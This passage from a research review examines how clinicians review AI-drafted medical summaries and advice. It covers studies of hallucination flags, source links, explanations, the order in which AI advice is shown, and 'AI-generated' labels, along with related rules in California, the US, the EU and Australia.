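The hallucination flags show no clear benefit either. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences when they had CARE, compared with 47% when they didn't. But in the reviews with CARE, they changed 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones. If the flags had caused the improvement, clinicians should have changed the flagged sentences more often. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would change flagged and unflagged sentences alike.

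The flags in this study came from an earlier version of CARE, and the researchers could not reproduce them from the current scores, so the study doesn't test the thresholds described above. The software also didn't record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag. A more informative trial would count the errors left in the final summaries, with scorers who didn't know which reviewers had seen flags. Bedi and colleagues say their next step is a study inside a health system, meant to measure over-reliance and the quality of corrections.

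### Bold type and supporting facts

CARE's flags were related to errors, so clinicians had at least some reason to look at them. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, tested bold type that was unrelated to errors. Their readers were lay people: 338 students, nearly all in business or economics, and 563 workers recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk.

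Each participant saw a patient's original discharge instructions beside a version written by GPT-4o. The researchers had altered critical medical details in some of the AI versions, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. Some participants saw key passages of the AI version in bold, and others saw plain text. All then rated their trust in the AI and its text from 1 to 5.

Bold type had no detectable effect on trust. In the second experiment, the estimated difference was 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), so any average effect was probably no more than a tenth of a point. The first experiment's estimate was much less precise, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.92.

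This is not evidence that flags fail, because Ahmed and colleagues put key passages in bold whether they were right or wrong. In the second experiment, the bold covered all six altered passages, but readers of the correct version saw bold type too, so readers could not use it to tell which version they had. The experiments also measured trust, not whether readers found the errors. The published analysis averages the effect of bold over correct and incorrect texts, so if bold had raised trust in the correct version and lowered it in the incorrect one, the two effects could have cancelled out.

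In the second experiment, some lay readers gained little from having the source in front of them. Participants trusted the correct version only 0.2 points more on average than the version with six errors. According to the published estimates, this difference disappears among people whose self-reported dependence on AI was about half a point above average on a five-point scale. Clinicians should be better at recognizing a wrong dose, but they usually have a much longer source to check.

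Highlighting the evidence for an answer can make people more willing to accept it, even when it is wrong. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a language model highlights the facts it uses from a question. People had up to two minutes to judge whether the model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. When the answer was right, highlights raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 84.5%. When it was wrong, people who saw highlights recognized this only 54.8% of the time, less often than people who saw none.

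Highlighting of this kind can still improve average accuracy if the model is usually right, as *HoT* argues. But clinicians review drafts to find errors, and highlights that make both correct and incorrect statements more convincing would lead them to sign faster and catch fewer errors. The participants were not clinicians checking medical text, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Flagging individual words

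When software flags a whole sentence such as "carvedilol 25 mg twice daily", the reviewer can't tell whether the drug, the dose or the frequency is in doubt. Marking individual words could save the reviewer from checking all three.

Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, developed a method for discharge summaries written for patients. They pass the finished summary through a language model twice, once with the hospital record and once without it, and measure how likely the model considers each word. One of their measures is

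log *p* (with the record) − log *p* (without the record)

where *p* is the probability of the word that actually appears. If the record raises the probability of "carvedilol" from 2% to 60%, the word probably came from the record. If the probability is 30% both times, the word fits the sentence but the record does nothing to support it. This can expose a fluent invention that a simple probability score would miss. The method combines hundreds of such measures, and learns from summaries in which medical experts have marked the unsupported facts.

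The researchers tested the detector on 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by AI. They scored it by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged words that are unsupported, averaged over looser and stricter settings. Random guessing would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the AI ones, because those are the shares of unsupported words in each. The best version of the detector scored 0.60 on the doctors' summaries and 0.31 on the AI ones.

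A score of 0.31 is far better than chance, but a reviewer would still face many false flags, miss many errors, or both. The task was hard partly because unsupported words were rarer in the AI summaries, which had only about one unsupported passage each. That also left few examples to learn from. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether word-level flags help anyone review a summary.

Detectors also disagree with people about where an error starts and stops. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test on several kinds of text, a language model prompted to find hallucinations marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled, or 75%. When it marked too much, it included 23 extra words on average, and when it marked too little, it left out 31. A second model classified 64% of the completely missed passages as labelling mistakes by people. If that is right, the detector marked at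 least part of about 89% of the genuine hallucinations. But if a mark leaves out 31 words, a wrong dose among them could look as though it had passed the check.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes another method for scoring passages, warns that readers may reasonably assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. The risk is greatest when software flags only the passages that vary between runs of a model, because errors the model makes consistently go unmarked. The paper advises designers to avoid visual signs that unflagged text is verified. A green tick beside every unflagged sentence would be one such sign.

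### Software that proofreads radiology reports

Studies of error flags on radiology reports have used much larger samples, but they mostly measure the software, not the reviewer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, gave 300 Chinese reports, each with at least one error, to three radiologists and to the language model Qwen3. The model found and correctly categorized 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for the radiologists, who took about ten times as long.

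In that comparison and in the proofreading experiment by Shen and colleagues, the model and the radiologists worked separately, so the radiologists never saw the model's flags. Both studies show that a model can find errors that radiologists overlook, but not whether radiologists would correct those errors if the software flagged them, or whether they would read the rest of the report less carefully. Both teams also counted only errors that a reader can find in the text, so they would not have counted a finding that the report omitted entirely.

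The share of flags that are right varies widely between these systems. On ordinary reports, 90% of flagged reports were flagged correctly in Wang and colleagues' study, and 56.5% of flags were right in Shen and colleagues' study. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, only 6.3% were right with a single prompt. That system found 12 to 14 errors per 1,000 reports, so even with a low rate of false alarms, false flags outnumbered true ones. The other two studies had more errors to find, and Wang's team found errors in 46 reports per 1,000.

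Two added steps, one that extracts the relevant parts of the report and one that rechecks each flag, raised the share of correct flags from 6.3% to 15.9%. The number of reports needing human review fell from 192 to 88 per 1,000, and the software found about as many errors as before. Reviewers would still have to dismiss about five flags for every correct one. Because the two versions find a similar number of errors but produce very different numbers of false alarms, a trial comparing them would be a useful test of whether radiologists correct more errors when there are fewer false alarms.

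## Experiments on previews, source links and explanations

Besides highlighting parts of a draft, a hospital could hold the draft back until the clinician has formed a view of the case, put the source next to each sentence, or have the model explain its reasoning. Researchers have tested most of these ideas on diagnostic advice and images, but they have tested source links on summaries of medical records.

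### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

If clinicians anchor on whatever they read first, one remedy would be to ask for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps at the start. The other answered alone, pasted their answers into the system, read its response and could then revise.

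Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, while those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% on their initial answers. The three-point gap could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

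Anchoring on good advice would produce the same result, so this isn't clear evidence against holding the AI's answer back. GPT-4 alone scored about 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who relied on it early would usually have gained. Comparing average scores doesn't show what either order does when the AI is wrong. The groups also differed in more than order, because physicians who answered first automatically got a table comparing their diagnoses with the AI's, which was optional for the others.

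In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's response and fell in 12. At least one physician in the other group caught a hallucination. GPT-4 had stated that a patient had a fever, and the physician replied that the case didn't say so. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F.

When physicians answered first, the AI unexpectedly anchored on their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. This happened even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's answer. An AI list that repeats the physician's diagnoses is of little use for catching errors. Developers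 could avoid the problem by having the model write its answer before it receives the clinician's, then showing it after the clinician has answered.

An older experiment does show what happens when the AI is wrong, although it tested lay people on questions about food. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

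When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, 64% of answers followed it if the advice appeared immediately, compared with 48% with the designs that made people think. The share of correct answers on these questions rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI got 49% right, so the designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer works better than just waiting.

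Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was about the same with the delay (57%) as without it (56%). Since participants did much better with the delay when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse with it when the AI was right. The published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those questions. At those rates, the designs would help only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If it were wrong on 5% of questions, they would lower accuracy by almost four percentage points. This estimate is rough, but it is consistent with Küper's study, in which the dermatologists also answered first and resisted both good and bad advice.

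Other research on timing is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own. A review of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), AI advice rarely turned a correct first answer into a wrong one. Clinicians with AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it. But GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time, so clinicians using AI missed many diagnoses that it could have given them.

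Answering before seeing the AI's advice probably protects clinicians' correct judgements but makes them miss some good advice, so it is most useful where the AI is often wrong or where a wrong answer does the most harm. It is hard to apply to drafts, because a physician who writes a hospital summary before seeing the AI's version has saved no time. None of these experiments tested a quicker version, in which the physician would note the main diagnoses, medication changes and follow-up plans before opening the draft, then use that list to check the draft for omissions.

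### Whether the AI's answer stays on file

A clinician may also hesitate to overrule an AI if the record will show the disagreement. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this with chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 images in four sessions, on average almost four months apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer.

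In three of the sessions, the radiologists saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from a real AI product. The researchers had invented the verdicts and deliberately made 12 of them wrong, marking four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. Before each session, the experimenter said whether the AI's verdicts would stay in the patient's file. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area on every image marked abnormal.

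| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Needless CT scans recommended when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Verdict kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Verdict deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Verdict kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong verdicts greatly increased missed cancers in all three conditions with AI, but the differences between those conditions are much less certain. The researchers analysed five radiologists, having excluded a sixth who guessed that the study was about his or her own behaviour. The five each read four images per condition, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three of 20 readings. Deleting the verdict instead of keeping it made no significant difference to missed cancers (p = 0.13). It significantly reduced needless scans (p = 0.03), but only by about two readings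 in 40.

The result for the box is odd, because the AI had called the images of all four missed cancers normal, so none of them had a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. The usual concern is the opposite, that people read unmarked material less carefully. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same 90 images three times, so practice could explain the improvement.

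The researchers attribute the effect of keeping the AI's verdict on record to liability, since agreeing with a recorded verdict may seem safer than contradicting it. Nobody could sue these radiologists over an experiment, so the effect could be larger in a hospital. Hospitals that want to monitor review need to keep the original draft to measure what clinicians changed, but if the effect also holds for text, keeping the draft might make clinicians less willing to change it.

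### Putting the source next to the draft

Showing the evidence beside a draft should make checking quicker. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor built for reports to patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure. A language model drafts each section from the patient's medication list, home measurements and a short dialogue, and the editor shows a chart of the relevant data next to the text. Three physicians reviewed 24 of these reports and estimated that they changed 8.3% of the content on average.

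The three physicians also rated the system on scales from 1 to 10, where 5 meant the same as writing the report by hand. The average ratings were 5.08 for ease of finding information and 4.79 for time saved, both close to 5. The researchers didn't time the physicians, so the finding that review took as long as before is based on the rating for time saved. One physician's average for time saved was 4.00, which means that physician thought reviewing drafts took more effort than writing.

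Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". They think physicians check everything, however good the draft is, because they remain responsible for every word. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't observe how thoroughly the physicians checked. They also didn't plant errors or include a version without charts, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes the physicians missed or what the charts contributed.

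Much stronger evidence that sources help people find errors comes from lay readers. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested summaries of clinic notes in which pointing at a phrase lights up the source passage beside it. In one example, the summary said that the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the linked passage said that the blood pressure was stable and that treatment should continue.

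Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, answered questions about notes whose GPT-4 summaries contained real hallucinations. They could always see the full note, but had the source links for only half the questions. They answered 12.5% of questions correctly without the links (5 of 40) and 70% with them (28 of 40). When the summaries were accurate, the links raised correct answers from 75% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers were also faster with the links.

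The improvement on hallucinations is too large to be due to chance, but the test made the links unusually useful. Each question was about the part of the summary that was wrong, so readers knew which part to check. Clinicians don't get that hint when they review a summary before signing it. The notes were also only about 300 words long. Clinicians would understand a note better than these readers even without links, so links would probably help them less with notes this short. Links might help them more with a hospital chart that takes an hour to search.

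Checking everything takes a long time, even with short documents. In a study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, two physicians typically took 10 to 25 minutes to verify and correct each summary of about 150 words and its links. The links also contain mistakes because a language model creates them after the summary is finished, by looking for matching passages. Of 159 links, 129 were completely correct, 18 differed slightly in meaning from the source and 12 were wrong. Most of the wrong links came from hallucinations, which had no proper source.

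Links can also help readers find omissions if they work in both directions. In the *Traceable Text* design, holding down a key highlights every source passage that has a counterpart in the summary. Unhighlighted passages are missing from the summary, although the reader still has to decide whether they matter. The experiment tested only hallucinations, so it didn't measure how often readers catch omissions.

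### How often clinicians look at the source

Commercial products already have source links. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that a clinician using its AI scribe can select any text in a note to see the matching part of the transcript, and then play the recording. A clinician who doubts a drug name can check it quickly this way. But the clinician must select the text first, so errors the clinician doesn't suspect will probably go unchecked.

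A study of heart failure summaries provides the best available clue to how often clinicians go back to the source. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients. For some patients the physicians had only the health record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes. When they had the summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone, without using the record, although this figure isn't a count of links opened.

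The physicians relied on the summary more for some topics than for others. They used it alone for 82.7% of questions about heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs. Skipping the record did no obvious harm, since 88.0% of answers from the summary were correct, compared with 86.4% of answers from the record alone. This shows that the summaries were about as good a source as a hurried search of the chart. Because the researchers planted no errors, it doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a false statement. The summary didn't significantly reduce the time they took per patient (9.5 minutes, compared with 10.3 without it).

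The references in that study were at the bottom of the summary, and physicians asked to see them by pointing at the text instead. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a similar design, in which clicking a summary sentence opens the original note at the matching line. The 46 participants, who ranged from medical students to senior physicians, gave it a high usability score of 86 out of 100. They said they wanted to verify only important or surprising statements. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it would miss an unremarkable false statement, such as a wrong but common dose.

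The study didn't measure whether anyone found errors, and two of its three authors worked for Abstractive Health, a company that makes summarising software. To choose each link, the software picks the source sentence most similar in wording and meaning to the summary sentence, and classes the match as verified if the similarity is at least 0.70. But similar sentences can contradict each other, as "the patient has diabetes" and "the patient does not have diabetes" do, so a false statement could get a high score from the source sentence that contradicts it. A reader who trusted the classification without opening the link would miss the contradiction.

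Links may also reassure clinicians who never open them. In the study of CORA described earlier, physicians who thought a cited source supported the answer were much more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. A link beside every sentence could similarly lead clinicians to assume that somebody has checked the whole summary.

A trial at Duke University's health system shows that a tool with citations can save time without an obvious loss of quality. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff complete tasks such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting, either with the health record alone or with Scout, a search tool that cites a source for every claim. Average time per case fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0 with Scout, and senior physicians who didn't know which tool had been used rated the two sets of results about equally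 accurate and complete. However, the researchers had told participants to verify Scout's output, which busy staff may not do unprompted. The trial also tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to accuracy.

### Explaining the AI's answer

An explanation gives a reviewer reasons instead of sources. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

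Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The brief answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, and either gain could be chance. The list seems to have done so little partly because radiologists followed it when it was wrong:

| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation otherwise correct | Wrong diagnosis followed, explanation also wrong |
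|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |

For the list, these figures show how often radiologists chose the first diagnosis. In three of the seven cases where that diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. A tidy list of medical problems in a hospital summary might make an omission harder to notice in the same way.

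The researchers also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognize bad advice. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with the brief answer (30.6%).

Some of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% for the brief answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for these differences. It disappeared in an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. This analysis isn't conclusive because it leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, but the 12-point gain probably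 overstates how much the explanation itself helped.

Image-based explanations have also failed to protect clinicians. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used chest X-rays and other clinical information to diagnose patients who had respiratory failure. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points if it came with a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image had most influenced the model.

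The researchers then showed the clinicians models deliberately trained to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps didn't prevent the fall, even though they highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the advice. But a heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's output, so the clinician has to infer from the highlighted bones that the output is based on age.

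Written reasoning is easier to understand because a radiologist can compare each claim with the scan. But the same model writes the diagnosis and the explanation, so it can make a wrong diagnosis sound well supported. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. For a summary or visit note, a link to the source is therefore likely to be a better check than an explanation, because the model didn't write the source. The clinician still has to open the link to catch a false statement.

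## Labels that say a text came from AI, and the rules behind them

A source label, such as "AI-generated", gives only the origin of a text, whereas a source link helps a clinician check a particular sentence in a draft. Software makers can add such a label at almost no cost, and some laws require it. The main experiments on these labels used diagnostic advice about X-rays, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries and notes.

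### The same advice under two labels

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with a short case description and written advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians saw it labelled as coming from AI and others as coming from an experienced radiologist. Each physician got wrong advice on two of the eight X-rays.

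Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used a similar design with 222 physicians, but all the advice was right, and some of it came with marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. They also analysed whether the label affected physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses.

| Effect of an "AI" label compared with a "radiologist" label | 2021 study (some advice wrong) | 2023 study (all advice right) |
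|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the advice | About 0.5 points lower among radiologists, no clear effect on others | No clear effect on either group |
| Accuracy of the physician's diagnosis | No clear effect on either group | Higher overall, but not clearly so in either group alone |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | Not a main outcome | 0.3 points higher (on a 7-point scale) among radiologists, no clear effect on others |

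In the 2021 study, the AI label lowered radiologists' ratings of advice about half as much as a real error did, which lowered them by about one point. But a low opinion of AI advice evidently doesn't make people check it better, since the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two labels. Many physicians followed wrong advice whichever label it had, and 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times they got wrong advice.

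The label may still have affected accuracy, because the published estimate for radiologists is so imprecise that the odds of a correct diagnosis could have been about twice as high under one label as under the other. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that the radiologists' ratings may not have reflected their real attitudes, because people sometimes give the answers they think others expect.

The higher accuracy in the 2023 study may reflect deference to the advice. All the advice was correct, so physicians who followed it more readily would have scored higher, but they would have scored lower if it had been wrong. When the X-ray had no marks, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.6). When it had marks, the published estimates imply that the label raised the odds by only about 20%.

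Radiologists were also more confident when the advice was labeled as AI, by 0.32 points. Across all the physicians, the difference was 0.19 points and could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.39). The extra confidence did no harm in this study, since most of the diagnoses were right, but it could discourage physicians from rechecking wrong advice. According to the paper's abstract, physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the results show a difference of only 0.03 points (p = 0.77).

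Both experiments compared an AI label with a label crediting an experienced radiologist, whereas a hospital usually chooses between an AI label and no label. A physician who sees no label on a summary may assume a colleague wrote it, or may not think about its origin. The participants also had to diagnose each patient themselves, which takes more thought than approving a finished note.

A longer description of the tool may not change much either. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) asked 420 US family and internal medicine physicians to imagine using a decision support tool called MedAssist for a patient who might need an antidepressant or a referral for an attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) assessment. Some physicians read more about the tool than others, but this had no significant effect on their confidence or on how much they thought the tool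 improved care.

Experience and the type of decision seemed to matter more. Physicians who had used AI or knew it well rated its contribution to their confidence and to the patient's care about 0.3 points higher on five-point scales. Those deciding about the drug said they relied more on their own examination than those deciding about the referral did. But the case was imaginary, and the physicians reported their attitudes and didn't have to find any errors. The study also left out some information a label could carry, such as the accuracy figure shown with the traffic lights in the trial described earlier.

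### Whether clinicians can recognize AI text

The clinician who signs a draft usually knows that AI wrote it, but the next doctor to read it may not. That doctor wouldn't need a label if AI text were easy to recognize.

In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025) showed 49 primary care clinicians 20 replies to patients, ten written by doctors and ten by GPT-3.5. The clinicians correctly identified 73% of GPT's replies but only 50% of the doctors'. The average of the two rates, about 62%, is a fairer measure than the 73% alone, because a clinician who answered "AI" every time would have identified all of GPT's replies and none of the doctors'. Guessing would give an average of 50%.

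Urologists did slightly worse with newer models and a different kind of text. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a new abstract for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists read these and the original abstracts, 60 in all. They recognized 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, an average of about 56%.

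The urologists recognized 57% of GPT's abstracts but 40% of Claude's, and they took Claude's for human work almost as often as they did the real human abstracts. Those who felt sure of their answer were no more likely to be right, and the urologists agreed with one another no more than they would by chance. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on a second reader, or the most confident one, to spot AI text.

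Recognition rates also vary by reader. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found averages from 24% among patients to 73% among clinicians, with the 73% coming from Kaur's study. Research abstracts follow a rigid format, which probably makes AI-written ones harder to tell from human-written ones than is the case with visit notes. A physician who has read a colleague's notes for years might notice a change in style. But hospitals can't count on that, so they need to put a label in the record if they want later readers to know that AI wrote a note.

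Recognizing AI text also doesn't guarantee finding its errors. In Kaur's study, clinicians who were good at spotting GPT's replies didn't rate the quality of the replies significantly differently from other clinicians.

### How a label could help or harm review

The main argument for a label is that it reminds people to check. This is plausible, especially for a later reader who would otherwise assume that a doctor had written every line after examining the patient. The uncertainty plot in Lester's pharmacy trial may have worked this way, though it also led to more needless rejections. But a label is easy to ignore. The London patient's false diabetes entry was labelled, and he was still invited to screening.

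A label can also make a text seem more reliable than it is. Some clinicians may expect AI to be thorough, or assume that the hospital tested the tool before buying it. The radiologists' added confidence in 2023 fits this explanation, though it doesn't prove it.

Other clinicians may distrust AI and discard good text. The radiologists' low ratings in 2021 suggest such distrust, but when making diagnoses they followed advice labelled as AI about as readily as other advice. If a label made half of a hospital's physicians too trusting and the other half too suspicious, the effects could cancel out in an average, and a study might find no overall effect even though both groups reviewed drafts worse.

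A label's initial effect may fade. Kim and colleagues cite a review that found physicians overrode more than 90% of alerts from decision support software, often apparently because they were overloaded. Overriding an alert isn't always a mistake, and some of those physicians will have read the alert and disagreed with it. But an "AI-generated" label that appears on every draft and needs no response is probably even easier to stop noticing than an alert, since most alerts appear only in certain cases and prompt the physician to respond.

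There is also a limit that no wording can overcome. A label that appears on every draft can't indicate which draft is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

odds of an error after seeing the label = odds before × *P*(label | error) / *P*(label | no error)

Here *P*(label | error) is the share of drafts with an error that carry the label, and *P*(label | no error) is the share of error-free drafts that carry it. If every draft has the label, both are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, a labeled draft still has a 5% chance of containing one.

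The label carries slightly more information in a record that mixes AI and human notes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI writes half the notes and 6% of them contain a serious error, compared with 4% of clinicians' notes. A reader who doesn't know who wrote a note should expect a 5% chance of a serious error, and the AI label raises that to 6%. By comparison, a flag from the invented detector described earlier multiplies the odds of an error by 17 (85% divided by 5%).

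A label on every draft can therefore only make clinicians more careful with all of them, which takes time. Suppose five of 100 drafts contain a serious error, and the label leads a reviewer to spend one more minute on each draft, which raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%. The reviewer spends 100 extra minutes to catch half an error more on average, or 200 minutes for each additional error caught. Many hospitals would spend that long to catch a serious error. It is harder to keep the reviewer spending the extra minute after thousands of drafts.

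Labels would be more informative if they varied with how the text was written or reviewed. A notice could mark only the paragraphs that AI wrote, or change from "not yet reviewed" to the name of the clinician who reviewed the draft. However, a later reader could take the clinician's name as proof of a careful check.

### California's notice to patients

Assembly Bill 3030, a California law in force since January 2025, requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information to tell them that AI generated the message and how to reach a human (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). In a phone call, the patient must hear the notice at the start and the end (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2024).

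The notice isn't required if a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed the message. The exemption treats a reviewed message as the clinician's own. This makes some sense, because the clinician takes responsibility for the advice and most patients can't check it themselves. But the exemption depends on clinicians catching errors, and they can miss errors even when they read the draft. Hospital records suggest that clinicians sign some drafts unedited, though some of those may have needed no changes.

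Hospitals also have a reason to prefer the exemption. Hu and colleagues describe a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, who were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had been involved, although they still valued being told. But a patient who knows that AI wrote a message may be more likely to question a false statement about their own history. Removing the notice removes that possible check when the clinician has missed the error.

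### Decision support rules in the United States

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). On 6 January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions with a new version.

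Software that summarises patient data may qualify for this exemption, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. Software that analyses medical images does not, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A tool that writes a radiology report from the scan would therefore not qualify, while one that drafts the impression from the radiologist's written findings might.

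The condition assumes that clinicians who can inspect the reasons for a recommendation will do so when it matters. The evidence on source links casts some doubt on this. In the study by Verma and colleagues, physicians answered most questions from the summary alone, although it included references to the original notes.

The FDA recognizes automation bias in its guidance. JD Supra reports that the agency considers it a particular danger when time is short, and that software for time-critical decisions remains subject to device regulation. A physician finishing 20 notes at the end of a clinic is also short of time, even if none of the notes is urgent.

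### Europe and Australia

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date generally applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An AI scribe that only writes notes may not count as high-risk.

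The article assumes that people who know about automation bias can counter it. Awareness probably helps a little, but the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians suggests that it is weak protection by itself. Requiring that people be able to override the system doesn't help when they don't notice an error. A developer could go further and add flags or source links that show reviewers where to look.

In 2025, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care published guidance specifically on AI scribes. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, quotes the Commission's warning that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete. The Commission also says that responsibility for the quality and accuracy of the notes "remains with the clinician".

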